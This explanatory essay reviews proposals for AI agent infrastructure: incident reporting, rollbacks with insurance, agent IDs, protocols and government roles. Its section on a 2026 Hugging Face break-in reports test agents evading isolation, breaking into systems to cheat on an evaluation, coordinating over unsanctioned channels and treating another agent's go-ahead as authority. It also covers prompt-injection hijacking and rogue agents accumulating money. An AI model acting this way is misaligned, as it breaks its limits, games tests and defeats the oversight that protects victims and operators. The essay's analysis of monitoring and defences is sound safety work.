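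False reports could overwhelm the investigators. A rival seller could have a thousand agents report honest reviews as attacks, and a criminal could file many false reports to distract regulators from a genuine one. Chan and colleagues suggest linking reports to verified identities, or requiring proof that a real person is behind each one. Companies may also withhold reports to protect their reputations. Confidential reporting, as in aviation, could make them more willing to share what went wrong, but Chan and colleagues think accountability will probably require some government intervention.

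### Who pays when the order is reversed

A rollback costs very little if the shop hasn't sent the camera yet. If the attacker has already collected it, a refund only moves the loss from the user to someone else.

Someone must also establish that an attack took place, or buyers who regret a purchase could falsely blame a prompt injection. Chan and colleagues suggest that an independent third party could decide, and that two users might agree in advance to reverse a deal if the third party found that one user's agent had hijacked the other's. Merchants may still resist reversals, because frequent ones would make demand hard to predict.

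Easy reversal also creates moral hazard, where people take less care when others bear the losses. Users would have less reason to watch their agents, and developers would have less reason to build good oversight layers. Chan et al. suggest offering rollbacks only to users who pay an insurance premium, a deductible or a share of each loss.

As an invented example of how much this might help, suppose that checking orders carefully cuts a user's yearly chance of losing $900 from 5% to 1%, and that the insurance has a $100 deductible and a 10% co-payment on the rest. This example leaves out the premium and the shop's profit margin.

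| Rule | User loses | Shop loses | Insurer loses | Developer loses | User's expected yearly saving from care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reversal | $900 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $36.00 |
| Free reversal at the shop's expense | $0 | $900 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Insured reversal | $180 | $0 | $720 | $0 | $7.20 |

The insurance restores a fifth of the user's original incentive to take care. It gives no direct incentive to the developer, who may be best placed to make the agent harder to hijack. Insurers could partly fix this by using data from oversight layers to charge more for covering agents with poor records. Users would then have a reason to choose safer agents, which would give developers a reason to build them.

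Some harm can't be undone. If the hidden text had asked for the user's medical history instead of a camera, no rollback could erase what the attacker had learned. A rollback also couldn't undo injuries caused by an agent that controls a robot. Chan and colleagues accept that such cases require prevention or compensation instead.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a much harder case than a stolen camera. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. The agents got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for ways to cheat on the test. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned channel. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation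 of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents coordinated.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI tools that look for unusual activity. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the attack within hours. It called the police and announced the breach on 16 July, but it still didn't know whose agents were responsible.

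On 19 July an internal security alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, and the next day it connected them to the breach. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July. Good forensic work by the victim had established what happened, but attribution depended on the operator checking its own records and coming forward.

We can only infer from these accounts which of the proposals would have helped. Oversight layers look the most promising. OpenAI already had systems that monitor its models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic, since OpenAI refined its monitoring while investigating the incident.

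Somebody would also have needed to act on a monitor's alerts. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July didn't know how significant this was. An alert in June did not stop the testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is a sensible response to ignored warnings, because staff are now expected to pause the activity when they are unsure.

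Better incident reporting inside OpenAI could therefore have helped by getting the May observations to the people deciding whether to continue. Reports from the agents themselves are a more speculative remedy. Some agents recognised the activity as wrong and refused to join in, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found no evidence that any agent tried to warn a human, according to the explanatory website *The Hugging Face Incident*. An easy way to report might have changed that, though agents would probably also need training to use it.

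The other interaction proposals would have helped less. Agent channels and commitment devices are of little use against a break-in, because an intruder doesn't need the target's cooperation.

An approved communication protocol would not have stopped agents from finding an unapproved route. Signed messages might have helped a little. One agent was unsure whether it had permission to continue, then took another agent's go-ahead as authorisation. A signature could have identified the sender, but the agent would still have needed to know that the sender had no authority to approve anything.

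Rollbacks can repair only part of the damage. Hugging Face removed the intruders' access by rebuilding the affected machines and revoking the stolen credentials, but it could not undo the agents' earlier access to private data.

OpenAI's follow-up tests suggest a remedy that the paper doesn't list. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the public ChatGPT product's instructions and surrounding software. Much of that setup consists of system-level interventions that OpenAI had switched off for the original tests.

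## Who would build it, and how governance bodies responded

OpenAI could switch its own safeguards back on without anyone else's agreement. Agent IDs and communication protocols need other organisations to accept them, so it is less clear who will build them.

### Adoption, incompatible systems and lock-in

Chan and colleagues expect network effects to largely determine which infrastructure spreads. A protocol becomes more useful as more people use it, so a company with a large network can beat a small company with a better design. Google, for example, introduced its A2A protocol with a group of large businesses already supporting it. Standards organisations could also help, since much agent infrastructure will extend existing internet protocols.

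Relying on big companies, however, could let a dominant developer promote its agents by building an ID or reputation system that doesn't recognise anyone else's. Chan and colleagues compare this to review sites, where a restaurant can't move its Yelp profile to Google. The EU's Digital Markets Act has encouraged digital platforms to work with each other, but it is unclear whether similar rules could apply to agents. A business that depends on advertising might also favour a protocol that makes it hard for agents to block adverts from other agents.

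Bad infrastructure can also be hard to replace once everyone uses it. One example is BGP, the protocol that the internet's separately run networks use to announce which addresses they can reach. Neighbouring networks pass these announcements on and route traffic accordingly. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube inside the country and accidentally sent its routing information abroad. Other networks accepted it because BGP can't verify such announcements, and YouTube went down worldwide.

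A verifiable version of BGP exists, but Chan and colleagues report that networks have been slow to adopt it because the benefits arrive only once enough others have switched. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 marketplaces share an insecure protocol for dealing with agents. Replacing it costs each marketplace $10,000, and a marketplace that switches then avoids $500 in fraud losses for every other marketplace that has also switched. The first to switch is down $10,000 until others follow, and it breaks even only when 20 others have joined it. If all 100 switched, each would be $39,500 better off, but each has a reason to wait for the others, so the insecure protocol may survive. In practice, a marketplace that drops the old protocol may also lose customers whose agents still use it.

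Chan and colleagues conclude that agent infrastructure will need good update procedures, and that specialised institutions could maintain it as the IETF does for the internet. This is sensible but vague. The IETF publishes the BGP standard but can't force anyone to use the safer version, so a similar body for agents would probably have the same weakness. Protocols are easier to change while they are young. MCP's maintainers, for instance, have released five versions in under two years.

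### What companies have reason to build

Chan argues in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure* that companies will build most of this infrastructure, even though governments usually provide roads and played a central role in the early internet protocols. Companies will build it because customers want agents that they can control and that get things done, but few customers will choose an agent because it makes the wider economy less fragile.

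| Purpose | Examples | Companies' incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Helping users control agents | Spending limits, previews of an agent's actions, undo functions | Strong, because people prefer agents they can control |
| Helping agents deal with websites and each other | Communication protocols, reputation systems, tools that block malicious bots | Strong, because agents become more useful and websites need protection from abuse |
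| Managing systemic risks | Shared monitoring, circuit breakers | Weaker, because buyers rarely consider these risks |

Companies with a strong incentive to build agent infrastructure may still design it badly. Chan notes that a company might set the default spending limit too high or hide the undo button for certain actions. It might also give its preferred agents faster access to a service, or secretly exempt them from its bot filters.

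Systemic risks are harder for companies to handle. If several businesses use the same AI company's agent to manage their inventory, an attacker could hijack all of their agents by planting one prompt injection on a supplier's website. Each business would see only its own losses. Companies could pool anonymised data about their agents to look for signs of large failures, much as the US Financial Stability Oversight Council does for financial risks. Chan also proposes "circuit breakers" that temporarily restrict agents in an emergency. A stock exchange could suspend trading by agents, as exchanges already do with all traders when prices move too violently.

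The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has already arranged for leading AI companies to share some information. But Chan thinks competition may keep them from sharing enough, so the case for government involvement is stronger for information sharing than elsewhere.

Even so, the only task he finds that clearly needs the state is giving access to systems that verify government IDs. For example, a business may want its agent to show an official ID to a new supplier. A contractor can write the protocol, but the government has to provide a way to check that the ID is genuine, such as a public key. This would cost relatively little in countries that already have digital IDs.

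For everything else, Chan et al. propose that governments monitor first. Consumer protection agencies would test whether new products leave users in control, treat all agents fairly and work with rival systems. Cybersecurity agencies would help organisations find weaknesses, and other agencies would track where agents are in use, including in critical infrastructure. If companies fell short, governments could regulate them, bring them together to agree on standards, or set up institutions to provide what was missing.

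There are good reasons for this caution. Governments may lack the technical skill to build the systems, and people may avoid government-built ones for fear of surveillance or censorship. Companies have also improved security without government orders, as when they championed HTTPS. IBM's decision to merge its agent protocol into A2A also supports Chan's position, since it suggests that companies would sometimes rather share a standard than compete over rival ones.

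Chan acknowledges that his analysis assumes companies respond fairly rationally to incentives, though large platforms may just be slow. It also leaves out places with poor digital access, where people could struggle to use agents at all.

But his financial examples seem to count against waiting. The US securities regulator standardised circuit breakers after the stock market crash of 1987, and the government created the Financial Stability Oversight Council after the crisis of 2008. In both cases, the disaster was the evidence that moved officials to act. Monitoring could prompt earlier action if it caught near misses, but companies have the least reason to disclose those. Reid and colleagues find that public databases mostly record dramatic failures, while companies don't share the subtler ones they discover internally.

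### Citations and independent agreement

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, listed "Infrastructure for AI Agents" on its website in May 2025. This is weak evidence of outside support because co-author Seth Lazar is a nonresident scholar there and Carnegie takes no institutional positions on public policy.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* carries more weight. It came out of a May 2026 meeting in Singapore and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from AI companies, universities and government safety institutes. They made societal resilience a separate priority because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Chan similarly argues that society needs a backup for when work on the agents themselves fails.

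The Singapore Consensus's section on infrastructure and institutions for agents cites Chan and colleagues and follows their three functions. According to the section, agreement is greatest on attribution, and developers increasingly give agents their own credentials. Compliance is uneven, however, and some popular agents ignore robots.txt, the file that tells bots which pages of a website to leave alone. Dealings between organisations now depend on protocols such as MCP and A2A. Tools for detecting and repairing harm are less mature, and most monitoring still happens inside individual systems.

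A companion report on managing the risks of agents cites the paper again under its principle of "traceable identity". The principle divides the work of identifying agents among several parties. Model developers signal important changes to their models, agent developers build the systems that issue credentials, and the organisations using the agents keep those credentials up to date. Cloud platforms tie credentials to a particular computing environment so that a thief can't use them elsewhere.

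The Singapore Consensus lists Chan among its contributors, so none of this is independent endorsement. The official measures the companion report describes are better evidence that others reached similar views. China's internet regulator has called for a central platform where people can look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and compliance certificates. A Chinese standards committee is also writing national standards for agent identity codes and for managing them. Singapore's own framework for agents treats identity as a way to establish who is accountable for each one. The companion report presents these as separate developments and doesn't trace them to Chan and colleagues.

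The Chinese plan combines something like agent IDs and certification, and probably gives the state a much larger role than Chan thinks necessary. Some American companies are behaving as he predicted. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent cryptographically signs the requests it sends to websites, and Cloudflare has a system for checking such signatures. A valid signature shows that a request came from the real agent, though it doesn't by itself identify the user.

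The Singapore Consensus expresses less confidence than Chan about what companies will do unprompted. It says that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but that market incentives alone were not enough to prevent them.

### Agents with no shared authority

The Australian government's industry department funded Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, to study what happens when agents interact across organisations. Their August 2026 report makes no policy recommendations and doesn't commit the government to anything. It sorts uses of agents into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that any two interacting agents share.

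| Tier | Who sets the rules | Example | Main means of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | An insurer's internal claims pipeline | The organisation's own permissions, logs and power to shut agents down |
| Federated governance | Several organisations by agreement, or a platform | Buyers' and sellers' agents on a marketplace | Shared identity systems, joint records and dispute procedures |
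| Open environments | No central authority | An agent dealing with strangers across the web | Each organisation's own precautions, plus any voluntary standards that both sides have adopted |

The tiers help explain why a proposal such as rollbacks can be easy to implement in one place and nearly impossible in another. Inside a company, staff can restore an agent's work to a saved state. A marketplace can impose a waiting period before a sale becomes final so that people have time to cancel. On the open web, a buyer may have no practical way to make a stranger return the money.

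Reid and colleagues cite *Infrastructure for AI Agents* on commitment devices, and they cite Chan's earlier work on agent IDs when they note that there is no one to issue such IDs. They devised the tiers themselves, and their account of open environments draws on Elinor Ostrom's work on systems with several independent authorities. So their agreement with Chan that agents need shared infrastructure is at least partly independent.

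They find that identity registries and reputation systems in open environments are "largely immature". Technical standards for agent credentials exist, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. Let's Encrypt solved the equivalent problem for HTTPS by giving websites free certificates through an automated service. A company that runs an agent platform can issue IDs to its own agents, but it has no incentive to issue them to agents it doesn't control. An agent run on a home computer may therefore have no way to get a trusted ID.

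This is a gap in Chan's account of what companies will provide. Reid and colleagues think a government-funded standards body may be best placed to fill it, but report that none has done so. Government funding may not be necessary, since Let's Encrypt is a non-profit with corporate sponsors. But its history does change the comparison between agent infrastructure and HTTPS, which became nearly universal partly because Let's Encrypt gave certificates away. A well-designed agent ID may also need an organization willing to provide it for free.

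Cancelling an ID is also difficult when no central provider is in touch with everyone who might check it. Existing decentralised systems deal with this by making credentials expire quickly, which suits short tasks better than agents that run for months.

Reputation systems depend on IDs, because otherwise an agent with a bad record can return under a new name or invent customers who praise it. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, roughly 88 per person. AI models that summarise feedback also tend to give praise too much weight. Reid and colleagues found no reputation system in use that solves both problems.

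Circuit breakers also become harder when several operators are involved. Chan's example of a stock exchange is an easy case because one organisation controls the trading. If an attacker tampered with a popular tool and agents on a dozen platforms downloaded it, no single operator could stop the damage. The operators would need to have agreed in advance on how to halt activity together, and it is unclear what legal protection they would have for doing so. According to Reid and colleagues, no standards body has brought them together to work this out.

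### How long to wait

Reid and colleagues argue that core infrastructure will be cheaper to build while open environments are still forming, and may be impossible to add once many agents depend on something else. BGP supports this view. But a government that acts early might lock in the wrong design. For example, a rule written in early 2025 that required every website to build a separate entrance for agents would look less useful now that agents are getting better at using websites made for people.

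The two concerns apply to different parts of the infrastructure. Companies already have good reasons to develop communication protocols, and can revise them as agents change. A trusted issuer of IDs and a plan for emergencies across platforms take a long time to organise, and no company has much reason to start. Governments could reasonably begin with the ID issuer and the emergency plan, and leave the protocols to companies.

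Gillian Hadfield, one of the paper's senior authors, favours earlier and firmer controls than Chan does, such as the strict identity checks that she, Hendrycks and Wu propose for high-stakes actions. They worry partly that rogue agents could accumulate money, and Reid and colleagues describe how this might happen. In experiments, more capable agents negotiated better deals. Such agents could spend the profits on computing power, become more capable, and earn more.

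A company can cap what its own agents spend, but this doesn't limit agents that have careless owners or have escaped their owners' control. Limits set by payment providers would cover more of these agents, though not those that use cryptocurrency. Reid and colleagues also take up a suggestion from Hadfield's separate work on agents in the economy to require a delay between an agent's decision and the resulting market transaction. The delay would give people and regulators time to respond to a runaway market, but it would also slow down every legitimate agent.

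These controls work best when a person or company is accountable for the agent. Chan and colleagues note that some scholars think sufficiently capable agents should eventually have legal rights. Reid and colleagues point out that the question becomes practical when an agent has no accountable principal, either because somebody set it up to act for itself or because it has outlived its owner. Legal personhood would let people harmed by such an agent sue it, and an agent with its own money could pay damages.

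But the threat of liability may not deter an agent, particularly a short-lived one, as it would a person. People could also avoid liability by acting through agents that own nothing. The Argentine bill for agent-run companies avoids part of this problem by requiring human owners. A victim could sue the company, which is already a legal person, though it might still have little money to pay damages.
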